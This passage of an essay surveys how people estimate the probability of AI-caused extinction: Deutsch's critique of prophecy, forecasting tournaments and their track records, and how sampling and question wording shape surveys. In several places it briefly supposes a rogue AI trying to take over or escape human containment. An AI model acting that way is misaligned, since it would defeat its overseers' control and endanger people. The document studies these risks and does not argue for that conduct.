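David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist who helped found quantum computing, has a more radical objection. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he distinguishes *prediction*, which follows from a good explanation, from *prophecy*, the claim to know what nobody can know yet. If new knowledge will significantly affect events, he says, no good explanation can predict "the outcome, or the probability of an outcome". To predict a discovery in detail, someone would already have to have made it.

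His example in Walker's interview *Against Bayesianism* is someone in 1900 trying to predict the future of energy. Scientists had only just discovered radioactivity and didn't know it could produce power, so the forecast would have left out nuclear energy. If the forecaster had learned about nuclear power, they might have concluded that it would largely replace fossil fuels and prevent global warming. That would have been wrong too, because nobody in 1900 could have foreseen an environmental movement that opposed nuclear power.

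When Joseph Walker asked whether people should use estimates like Toby Ord's one in six to decide which existential risks to address, David Deutsch answered, "Absolutely not." He made an exception for probabilities that come from a good explanation. For example, astronomers can calculate the chance of a collision with an asteroid from the asteroid belt, but not with an object from much farther away. Estimates of extinction from AI would not qualify, because the outcome depends on what people learn about controlling AI, and perhaps on what AI systems themselves discover.

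Deutsch thinks trying to prophesy makes people too pessimistic. Someone who imagines the future using today's knowledge can see many of the problems but none of the solutions that people have yet to discover. Deutsch tells a story about a condemned prisoner who wins a year's reprieve by promising to teach the king's horse to talk. Within the year, the king might die, or the prisoner might escape or learn a trick that makes the horse seem to talk. The prisoner can't know today which idea will save him, so he shouldn't plan as though none will come.

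Deutsch's *principle of optimism* is, in full, "All evils are caused by insufficient knowledge." In his book's chapter on optimism, he presents this mainly as an explanation of failure and denies that it prophesies success. If the laws of physics allow people to solve a problem, only ignorance can stop them, but they may not learn enough in time. He told Walker that every earlier civilisation was destroyed, and that a little more knowledge, of hygiene or irrigation for instance, would have saved them. AI could therefore kill everyone even if the principle is true. Deutsch does expect progress to continue, but in *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch* he told Horgan that this is a second sense in which he is optimistic.

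Deutsch's objection applies to reassurance as much as to alarm. He defines *blind optimism* as proceeding as if one knew that bad outcomes won't happen, and *blind pessimism* as avoiding everything not known to be safe. Zender's example of blind optimism is the builders of the Titanic, who called it "practically unsinkable". Deutsch writes that "Both are prophetic." If he is right, Belrose and Pope's 1% is no more legitimate than Yudkowsky's supposed 99%. But Deutsch himself made a confident claim about the effects of knowledge nobody has yet when he told Walker that strict controls on new technology would be a recipe for the destruction of civilisation, because only rapid growth of knowledge can save it.

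*wizards and prophets of ai draft for comment* points out that a rogue AI, like humans, could make plans and create knowledge. So someone who believes that humans can overcome any obstacle, given the right knowledge, has reason to worry about an AI with the same ability.

Other critics question the claimed bias towards pessimism. In *david deutsch on how to think about the future*, a discussion of one of his talks, a commenter objects that it is inconsistent to expect the future to be better than one expects. A forecaster who knows that an estimate leaves out undiscovered solutions should lower it. Deutsch could answer that nobody knows by how much, but people can have some idea of whether a discovery is coming without knowing what it will be, as when they expect doctors to have better cancer treatments in 20 years. Deutsch cites the moon landing, for which Kennedy said engineers would need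 alloys they had not yet invented. Deutsch says people could rationally expect the mission to succeed even though nobody could say how probable success was. But those who voted for the money must have thought success likely enough to justify the cost.

### Can anyone act without an estimate?

The same is true of decisions about AI. Suppose a safety rule would cause 100,000 deaths by delaying medical uses of AI, but would halve the risk of extinction. With 8 billion people alive, the rule saves more lives than it loses, on average, if the risk without it is above 1 in 40,000. Someone who rejects the rule only because it would cause too many deaths is treating the risk as lower than that, even if they never state a number. They may have other reasons, such as doubting that the rule would work, so a decision doesn't always show how likely someone thinks extinction is. But people who refuse to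 estimate the risk still have to decide whether to support the rule.

Followers of Karl Popper, the philosopher who most influenced Deutsch, have an alternative to assigning probabilities. Masrani, in *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, suggests proposing actions, criticising them, and choosing the one that best survives. If more than one survives, the criticism continues. This is a good way to find flaws in a plan, and many decisions need nothing more. It is less helpful when every option has a serious drawback. "This rule will delay cures" and "without this rule everyone may die" are both good criticisms, and it is hard to weigh them without some idea of how likely extinction is without the rule.

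Gowers is a weak counterexample. He joined the advisory panel of Tsimerman's institute partly because he didn't know how worried to be, but joining a panel takes so little effort that almost any credible risk would justify it. Gowers also reports Tsimerman's argument that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save over eight million lives in expectation. That calculation still requires a guess about how much their work would reduce the risk, even though it doesn't require an estimate of the total risk.

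Narayanan and Kapoor face a similar difficulty. They say that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk. A reader asked how they could be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk. They could fairly reply that we can sometimes tell which of two policies is more dangerous without measuring the risk of either, but that reply needs its own argument. The same reader agreed that governments should prefer policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and added that the policies should also help if the risk is high.

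### Not knowing is no reason for a low number

The economist Tyler Cowen has argued that nobody can foresee the effects of a technology as radical as AI, that existential risk is only one "distant possibility" among many, and that people should press ahead. Scott Alexander, who put the risk at 33%, calls this the safe uncertainty fallacy in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. He imagines astronomers spotting an alien starship 100 miles long on its way to Earth. Nobody would know what was going to happen, but that would be no reason to relax. Listing 100 things the aliens might want wouldn't show that there is only a 1% chance they will kill us, because the items aren't equally likely. *Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well* compares AI researchers who can't say what will happen with security engineers who don't understand the system they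 are supposed to protect, and argues that their ignorance should make people more worried.

Ignorance isn't a reason for a high number either. titotal describes an imaginary friend, Ed, who knows nothing about supervolcanoes. Ed thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that Yellowstone won't have a giant eruption in the next 50 years, so he puts the chance at 5%. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, which makes Ed's answer about 700 times too high.

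Alexander's own rule is that someone with no information about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. Chugg and Masrani call this default insane in the podcast episode *69 contra scott alexander on probability*, and it does have a problem, because the answer depends on how the possibilities are divided. If they are "AI kills everyone" and "AI doesn't", giving each the same probability puts extinction at 50%. Splitting the second into "AI kills some people" and "AI kills nobody" lowers that to 33%. This is the same mistake as counting the aliens' possible motives. It matters less in practice than it seems to, because Alexander also says that nobody is completely ignorant about AI. We know, for example, that most technologies don't destroy the world. But then the estimate depends on how we weigh what we know, and the 50% rule doesn't help with that.

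### What a number is good for

Alexander's better argument for probabilities is that they are clearer than words. In Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, he points out that humans are "very unlikely" to reach Pluto by 2050 and also "very unlikely" to reach the Andromeda galaxy, although the second is far less likely. A space agency might also plan differently for a 5% chance of reaching Mars than for a 25% chance, though people would call both unlikely.

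People can give a probability without claiming to know much. Alexander gives a 50% chance of heads both to a fair coin and to one he suspects is biased in an unknown direction, although he knows much more about the fair coin. Anyone can ask how much evidence is behind a probability. That is a good answer to the charge of false precision as long as people do ask and the explanation is repeated with the number, but in public debate the explanation usually gets left out. Cosmos Institute adds that people can't defend a p(doom) as a rough way of speaking and then use it to decide how to spend hundreds of millions of dollars.

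Stating a number also makes it easier to hold people to account. Someone who calls extinction a distant possibility can claim to have been right almost whatever happens. If they say 1%, others can notice if the figure changes without explanation. This works best on questions that will be settled soon. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves support forecasting AI milestones, because forecasters can build a track record on them, but they warn that a question precise enough to settle may no longer cover what people care about. More than 1,300 people on the forecasting site Metaculus together gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast, but only because the small print defined parity as performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science.

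### A range instead of a point

A forecaster who finds 10% too exact can give a range instead. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) recommends this for ordinary faults. An evaluator could say that an AI model has a 25% to 50% chance of producing inaccurate information, rather than a 40% chance. The range describes the evaluator's beliefs given the available evidence, and comparing it with coin flips or dice can help others interpret it.

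An honest range for the probability of extinction may have to be very wide. Besides the lack of useful data and false modesty, titotal lists six reasons why estimates vary so much. Some of the inputs are always made up. Nothing limits how wrong a very small probability can be, whereas someone guessing the population of Tanzania at least knows that it is below a billion. People's answers are influenced by numbers they have just seen. Errors multiply in calculations with several steps. Ordinary biases affect everyone, including people who would rather not think about doom and people whose careers depend on it. Forecasters also copy one another. If a prominent thinker says 5%, others may settle near 5%, and their agreement then looks like independent support, so even a narrow spread of opinion would not justify a narrow range.

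A wide range may not settle a decision. The safety rule is worth having if the risk is above 1 in 40,000, so a range from 1% to 30% is enough to justify it. A range from one in a million to 10% isn't enough to decide either way, because it includes values on both sides of that threshold. Taking the middle of the range only brings back a single number, which would again depend heavily on whether we used the plain or the geometric mean.

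New evidence may not narrow a forecaster's range much. If a forecaster whose range is 0.01% to 50% finds evidence that is ten times as likely if AI is going to kill everyone as if it isn't, the range becomes roughly 0.1% to 91%. Both ends are higher, but the forecaster is about as undecided as before. To narrow the range, the forecaster needs a reason to reject some of the assumptions behind one end of it, such as the assumption that people could contain an AI that was trying to take over.

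titotal concludes that estimates this uncertain are more likely to confuse people than to inform them. That is often true of a single figure quoted without its reasons. A range can still be useful if the forecaster says which assumptions produce each end, because researchers then know what to investigate. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* recommends asking which assumptions matter, what evidence would change the assessment, and which measures would work across all the plausible cases, even where nobody can give a precise probability.

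## Forecasters' estimates and their record of accuracy

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that skill at predicting elections carries over to AI. Researchers can now partly test this, because since 2022 they have collected estimates of extinction risk together with forecasts on shorter-term questions, some of which now have answers.

### The tournament of 2022

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It recruited 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Over four stages they made forecasts, argued in teams, wrote down their reasons and revised their answers.

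Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 yet. For questions with deadlines after 2030, the organisers therefore used *reciprocal scoring*, in which participants also predicted each other's answers and scored better the more accurate those predictions were. They also offered money for arguments that persuaded other participants.

The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. "Extinction" included any outcome that left fewer than 5,000 people alive. The medians were 12% and 2.13% for a catastrophe in which AI kills over a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. These numbers are now mainly of historical interest, because participants made their last changes on October 31, 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out.

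The two groups disagreed about other dangers too. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 6% chance of extinction by 2100 from any cause, and the median superforecaster 1%. They were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. The superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe almost twice as likely as one from AI. Even so, both groups gave AI the largest share when asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among the dangers.

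Teams that argued for low estimates said mainly that human-level AI might not arrive in time, since earlier predictions of it had failed, and that even a hostile AI would struggle to kill nearly everyone. One team pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara and about 10,000 live in tribes with no outside contact.

Months of argument changed few minds. Some participants later blamed the format, in which teams of a dozen or so mostly anonymous people exchanged written comments. One of them needed 90 minutes for a single forecast about pandemics and often waited over a week for feedback. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, would have preferred to focus on a few central questions, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. These obstacles make the lack of agreement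 only weak evidence that the two sides can't persuade each other. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes the Forecasting Research Institute's second attempt, in 2023, with two smaller groups. One group put the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at about 20%, and the other put it at 0.12%.

Participants who were best at predicting other people's answers gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction, whatever the cause. This may not be good evidence for the low estimates, because the superforecasters beat the experts only at predicting other superforecasters. They are a small group and often discuss forecasts with one another, so their scores may mainly reflect how well they know their colleagues.

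### Estimates from 2026

In February 2026, before the Summit on Existential Security, 59 leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and existential risk estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The median estimate was 25% and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine people said 70% or more. Most people who attend such a summit already think the danger is serious, so these figures do not represent AI researchers in general.

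The survey answers aren't estimates of extinction either. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. Another didn't count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it. When others discussed the survey online, Buck Shlegeris put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%. He mostly agreed with the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who guesses that a takeover would have about a 25% chance of causing human extinction within 300 years. Multiplying the two figures gives about a 9% chance of extinction.

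A broader group gives much lower figures. The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a panel that answers questions about AI every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) explains that the panel consists of experts, superforecasters and members of the public, and that the experts include economists as well as computer scientists. The institute reports that in May and June 2026 the panel's median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity at 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100.

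The same experts put the risk by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The medians for a catastrophe by 2030 were 0.08% and 1%, so the estimated risk was about 12 times as high under rapid progress, compared with 5 times for 2100. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* argues that even the slow scenario assumes far too much progress, so the 2% may not apply to a world in which AI stalls.

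The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of this survey gives no superforecaster median for a catastrophe on that scale. It gives one only for a much smaller harm, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The superforecasters' median estimate was a 70% chance of such an event by 2050, higher than the experts' 62%.

| When | Who | Outcome | Deadline | Median |
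|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Superforecasters | AI causes extinction (under 5,000 people left) | 2100 | 0.38% |
| 2022 | AI experts | AI causes extinction (under 5,000 people left) | 2100 | 3% |
| 2022 | Superforecasters | AI kills over 10% of people | 2100 | 2.13% |
| 2022 | AI experts | AI kills over 10% of people | 2100 | 12% |
| February 2026 | AI safety leaders | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, cause not specified | 2100 | 25% |
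| May–June 2026 | Panel experts | AI kills over 10% of people | 2100 | 5% |
| May–June 2026 | Panel experts | The same, if progress is slow | 2100 | 2% |
| May–June 2026 | Panel experts | The same, if progress is rapid | 2100 | 10% |
| May–June 2026 | Panel experts | AI-driven event kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | 2050 | 62% |
| May–June 2026 | Panel superforecasters | AI-driven event kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | 2050 | 70% |

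The table's 12% and 5% estimates cover the same outcome and deadline, but the 12% came from AI experts who had volunteered for a long tournament about existential risk, and the 5% came from a wider range of professions. The lower figure is therefore not good evidence that experts have become less worried since 2022. The 25% isn't comparable with either, since it includes futures in which AI takes control and kills nobody.

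### How the first 38 forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. They covered AI, nuclear weapons, bioweapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters did about equally well overall, and that both did much better than educated members of the public.

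Both groups underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities both groups had assigned to four results that AI systems later achieved.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
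| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts gave the Olympiad result a probability 3.7 times as high as the superforecasters did. All four results reflect the same surprise, that AI improved faster than people expected. If they count as a single result, the average probabilities of 24.6% for the experts and 9.7% for the superforecasters favour the experts by only about 2.5 to 1. Multiplying the four likelihood ratios would give about 65 to 1, but that would require the results to be independent. The experts therefore anticipated AI progress somewhat better than the superforecasters, though they also underestimated it.

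The superforecasters did better than the experts on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, when the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster change in both fields, which is also why they were less wrong about AI.

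Individual experts and superforecasters did no better than two simple rules, which were to predict no change or to extend the current trend. The no-change rule did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. The same rule would put the probability of extinction at zero every year, and it would be right until extinction happened. A good score on questions like these is therefore poor evidence that someone can judge the chance of a rare disaster.

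The participants' median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. It may also have been slightly more accurate than the no-change rule, but it wasn't more accurate than extrapolating the trend. The median's advantage over individuals is a reason to pay more attention to a group's median than to any one famous person's p(doom), at least if the group's members don't all share the same bias.

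The institute had hoped that accuracy on the early questions would show whose views on extinction to trust, but the correlation between accuracy and those views was close to zero. The most accurate quarter of participants didn't hold a distinctive view of the danger. Luck has a large influence on a score from only 38 questions, so it could hide a modest relationship between forecasting skill and views on extinction. But the tournament's results don't yet show that better forecasters worry more or less about AI than others do.

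AI forecasters now match the best humans on ordinary questions, but the four leading models on the Forecasting Research Institute's dashboard produced estimates ranging from 1.5% to 7.5% for the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050.

### How fast progress overtook the forecasts

The panel's first forecasts about AI also look poor in hindsight. In August and September 2025, its experts estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, a list of famous open problems in mathematics. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports median estimates of 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Experts with low estimates pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. One expert thought that current AI couldn't do this kind of creative work.

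In September 2026, about a year after the survey, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids. The panel's 10% for 2027 now looks too low, though its 60% for 2040 was not really a mistake, since it made such a result more likely than not. Events with a 10% chance do sometimes happen, so the 2027 forecast wouldn't mean much by itself, but many other forecasts missed in the same direction. Todd's October 2026 review reports a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers whose median date for AI to solve such a problem was about 2054.

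Todd also checked his own forecasts. He had given a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem by December 2027. He had also expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, a more optimistic forecast than most. The score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annual revenue to be $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it reached $100 billion by July.

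Todd attributes his errors mainly to two causes. He had assumed that AI progress, which sped up in 2024, would fall partway back to its earlier rate. He had also misread test scores. A rise from 2% to 4% looks tiny, but if scores are doubling, it is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. He says that he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his later forecasts were more accurate. People can learn from these errors, so a forecaster's poor record in 2022 is not a reason to ignore everything they say in 2026.

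The superforecasters have changed their minds a good deal. In a survey after the 2022 tournament, they gave a 13% chance that by 2070 cheap AI could fully replace human labour or transform the economy as profoundly. In a survey from April and May 2026, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the panel's superforecasters gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that human-level AI exists. Assuming that happens, their median year for it was 2047, three years earlier than the experts'. The later definition leaves out physical work, but that probably explains only part of the change. In earlier surveys, the experts usually predicted more progress than the superforecasters when the two groups disagreed, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

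Even the revised forecasts may underestimate the pace of AI progress. In the same survey, forecasters predicted the length of software tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert. When the survey opened, the record was 1.5 hours. Experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and superforecasters expected 3.5. On May 8, before the survey closed, the AI evaluation organisation METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a new Anthropic model.

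Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now. He also found that the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic about AI's abilities.

### Do errors about progress mean errors about danger?

If people expected too little from AI, they may also have underestimated the danger. For the superforecasters of 2022, the size of this effect can be estimated from their own answers. After the tournament, the organisers asked them to assume that human-level AI would arrive by 2070. Their median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%. (The starting figure is lower than 0.38% because not everyone answered the later survey.)

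If they had put the chance of human-level AI by 2070 at 70% instead of 13%, and changed nothing else, their estimate of the total risk would have been higher. At 13%, the worlds with human-level AI contribute 0.13 × 1%, or 0.13%, to the total. The remaining 0.095% must come from the other 87% of worlds, so the risk in those is about 0.11%. At 70%, the total becomes 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 0.11%, or about 0.73%. This calculation is rough, because medians of different questions don't combine exactly, but it suggests that correcting the error would roughly triple their estimate. Certainty that human-level AI would arrive by 2070 would raise it only to 1%.

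The same assumption raised the AI experts' median from 2% to 6%. Their estimate was about nine times the superforecasters' at first, and still six times as high when both groups assumed human-level AI. Most of the disagreement must therefore be about something else, such as whether people can control such systems or whether an AI could reach every isolated community. McCluskey, however, guessed that about half of the disagreement over AI's impact this century came from different expectations of how powerful it would become. Both can be true, because people who agree that human-level AI will arrive may still disagree about how far beyond that level it will go.

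The safety leaders who expected human-level AI sooner tended to give higher estimates of the danger, but the correlation was weak, at −0.25. Differences in expected dates were associated with only about 6% of the variation in estimates of danger (the square of the correlation).

Tripling the estimate may be too small a correction. The question assumed that human-level AI would arrive at some point up to 2070. If it arrives around 2030, people will have much less time to prepare, and both optimists and pessimists on the 2026 panel agreed that faster progress raises the risk for this reason. The 1% may also be wrong for the same reason as the 13%. McCluskey recalls that many superforecasters suspected recent AI progress was the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments, and that he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. Forecasters who dismissed the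 evidence about progress this way may have dismissed the arguments about danger just as quickly.

But part of the case for low estimates doesn't depend on how fast AI improves. People in remote places such as the Sahara are no easier to reach now that AI scores 94% on FrontierMath. The economic forecasts also suggest that great technical ability can arrive well before large effects on the world. This lends some support to Narayanan and Kapoor's account of slow adoption, but it is less reassuring about an AI that acts without waiting for people to adopt it.

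The people who predicted AI progress most accurately also disagree about the danger. Todd counts *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, among the most accurate forecasts, with events moving 70% to 90% as fast as it described. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave Carlsmith an overall estimate of 65% for an existential catastrophe by 2070. Dario Amodei, one of the company leaders whose forecasts did comparatively well, puts the chance of a very bad outcome at 25%. Both figures are far above the superforecasters', but someone who trusted the best predictors of AI progress would still have to choose between them.

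The record is a fair reason to raise the low estimates from 2022 severalfold, and to give superforecasters' opinions about AI less weight than their success in other fields would suggest. It doesn't justify raising 0.38% to 25%. That would require evidence about whether AI systems will have dangerous aims and whether people can stop them, and hardly any of the questions answered so far were about either.

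### What the next answers could settle

More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote an influential book on superintelligence, will by then have affirmed that human-level AI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If it happens, the evidence will favour the experts by nine to one, but if it doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 0.99/0.91, or about 1.09 to one. Either result will be better evidence of which group understands AI progress than of which group understands the danger.

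In the tournament, the participants most and least concerned about AI disagreed enormously about extinction but mostly agreed on 45 nearer-term questions. Even a full set of answers to those questions may not show which group is right about extinction, because both expect much the same things to happen by 2030.

The 2026 panel's question about an event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage is closer to the danger. Experts and superforecasters both gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens by 2050, will happen by 2031. Combined with their 62% and 70% estimates for 2050, this gives about a one-in-six chance by 2031. Such an event would show how well people respond to a serious warning, but it would do little to settle which group's forecasts to trust, because both gave it nearly the same probability.

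## How sampling, question wording and interests shape the numbers

The medians in these surveys range from 0.38% to 25%. Some of that gap may have little to do with how well anyone reasoned, because a median also depends on who answers and how the organisers phrase the question.

### Who answers

An event at Harvard in March 2026 is an extreme case of sampling shaping the numbers. Nate Soares presented the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and discussed it with Greg Kestin of the physics department, who raised counterarguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that before the talk, the median attendee put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment between 40% and 60%. A 2023 survey of AI researchers asked nearly the same question and got a median of 5%.

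The obvious explanation is that people who attend an evening lecture with that title are mostly worried already. Before the lecture, 93% of attendees agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates who were given the same sentence in 2024. The Harvard question also included an instruction to assume that AI companies carry on largely unimpeded, which may have pushed answers up.

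After the event the median was between 60% and 80%, but the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people who answered both times, 54 gave the same answer, 29 gave a higher one and 6 gave a lower one. Most of those who had heard little about the subject raised their estimates, while none of the ten self-described experts did and two lowered theirs. There was no comparison group, so nobody can tell how much of the change came from the arguments rather than social pressure, which Kestin and Soares mention as a possibility.

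The 2023 survey is much better. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022, and 2,778 replied. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the headlines were all variations on the claim that researchers saw a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity.

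Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) had a response rate of 15%, and a commenter suspected that unconcerned researchers had not opened it and would have answered differently. Katja Grace's organisation, AI Impacts, replies to this kind of criticism in its *FAQ*. The invitation gave the topic as the future of AI progress and didn't mention risk. The organisers paid people $50 to take part, and 95% of those who answered anything reached the end, so few can have quit because of the questions about extinction. The best check is the median among people who said they had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, which was also 5%.

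Women responded at about two-thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People with undergraduate degrees from Asia also responded less often than average, but gave higher estimates of the danger.

After these checks, I find it hard to believe that activists produced the 5%. But a small difference in opinion between respondents and non-respondents would be enough to move the median. Of those who responded, 58% gave at least a 5% chance to "extremely bad" outcomes such as extinction. If 48% of non-respondents would have done the same, the median for the whole group would be below 5%. Even if non-respondents were only half as likely as respondents to give 5% or more, a third of all the researchers would still do so. The survey is therefore strong evidence that many AI researchers take the danger seriously, and weaker evidence that 5% is the typical estimate.

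Even a perfect response rate wouldn't remove every source of bias, because people choose whether to work in AI. Someone who thinks AI may kill everyone might avoid the field, as Kestin and Soares point out, and someone who expects AI to achieve very little might avoid it too.

The 2022 tournament had a similar problem. Among its experts, 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of its superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, and many people in it consider AI a leading danger. This difference in attendance could explain part of the gap between the two groups' estimates, but the percentages don't show how much. They also don't show whether the meetups made people worry about AI or people who already worried were more likely to attend.

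*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned, and Grace and colleagues found that researchers who had thought more about the subject gave higher estimates. This may be because learning the arguments makes people worry, or because people who find the arguments silly stop reading about them.

### What the wording does

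Grace and colleagues randomly gave each researcher one of three questions about extinction.

| Outcome in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

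The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high answers. An accurate headline could give a figure as low as 5% or as high as 19%.

Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so the third answer should be no higher than the first. It was higher in both 2022 and 2023, and in groups of this size, chance alone would produce a difference in means as large as the one in 2023 less than 1% of the time. Naming a cause may have made the outcome seem likelier, as in the conjunction fallacy. Some researchers may also have read the question as "if humans can't control AI, how likely is extinction?"

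The post *is it so much to ask* concludes from such results that the researchers weren't thinking carefully. In its strongest example, the researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than humans by 2047, but gave 2116 as the date for every *occupation*. Those ought to be nearly the same event. Wording made far less difference to the answers about extinction, changing them by at most a factor of two.

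All three questions cover disempowerment as well as extinction. AI Impacts says it is unclear how much of the probability is for literal extinction, and that some evidence suggests the share is low. This was left out of the headlines about wiping out humanity.

The largest reported wording effect comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of 912 college graduates. When asked for percentages, they gave a median chance of 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction from AI. In a follow-up, the institute first gave people from the same sample examples of probabilities, such as 1 in 300,000 for dying from lightning and 1 in 10 million for a newborn becoming US president, then asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X". The median was 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI, which is 600,000 times lower than 2%.

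Neither set of answers looks like a considered belief. At the second rate, 1 in 15 million by 2100, humanity could expect to last over a billion years, roughly a thousand times as long as a typical mammal species. The follow-up also changed both the format and the examples, so we don't know which one mattered. Another survey could test this by combining the odds format with everyday examples, and percentages with rare ones.

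AI Impacts doubts that AI researchers would be as easy to sway. It argues that a person whose real guess is one in a million might round it to 0% or 1%, but would be unlikely to answer 5%. That argument is weak, because the college graduates did something very similar. Its better argument is that many researchers answered 10% or 50%, and it would be strange if all of those answers were confused attempts to express tiny numbers. Researchers are also more used to probabilities than the public is. But the proper test is to repeat the experiment on researchers, and AI Impacts knew of only one group in which anyone had seen the effect.

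Even people who understand probabilities tend to pick round numbers, so the median answer can stay the same when opinions change. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean probability that researchers gave to extremely bad outcomes fell from 14% to 9%, and the share giving at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. The median was 5% in both years, as it had been in 2016.

Published estimates can also influence answers, an effect called *anchoring*. The tournament's organisers gave participants a list of seven earlier forecasts of the risk from AI, four of which were exactly 5%. The AI experts' median was 3%. One participant, who had put extinction at 22%, suspected that others treated Toby Ord's 10% as the "doomer" position and didn't want to go above it. If so, the anchor would have lowered some estimates while raising others. The superforecasters saw the same list and still gave 0.38%, so it can't have influenced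 them much. Nobody in the tournament got a different list, so the effect can't be measured.

Sometimes the error is in how survey results are reported. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that its panel of experts gave a 23% chance to rapid AI progress by 2030. But the institute had asked the experts what share of panellists would, in 2030, choose the rapid scenario as the closest match to reality. A forecaster who is sure that a candidate will get 23% of the vote doesn't think the candidate has a 23% chance of winning. The institute corrected the report after titotal and others pointed this out.

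Definitions of catastrophe cause similar trouble. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk. The experts gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if nobody takes further precautions. These figures sound far more alarming than those from any survey of extinction, partly because "catastrophic" could mean over a million deaths, over $100 billion of losses, or civilisation-scale harm to something intangible, such as democracy. Hurricane Katrina caused more than $100 billion of damage. Saeri and colleagues warn that small changes to these thresholds could move some of the risks across the 10% line.

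### Biases in both directions

Researchers can measure a wording effect by giving different people different versions of a question. Claims about psychological bias in this debate are mostly extrapolated from experiments on other topics.

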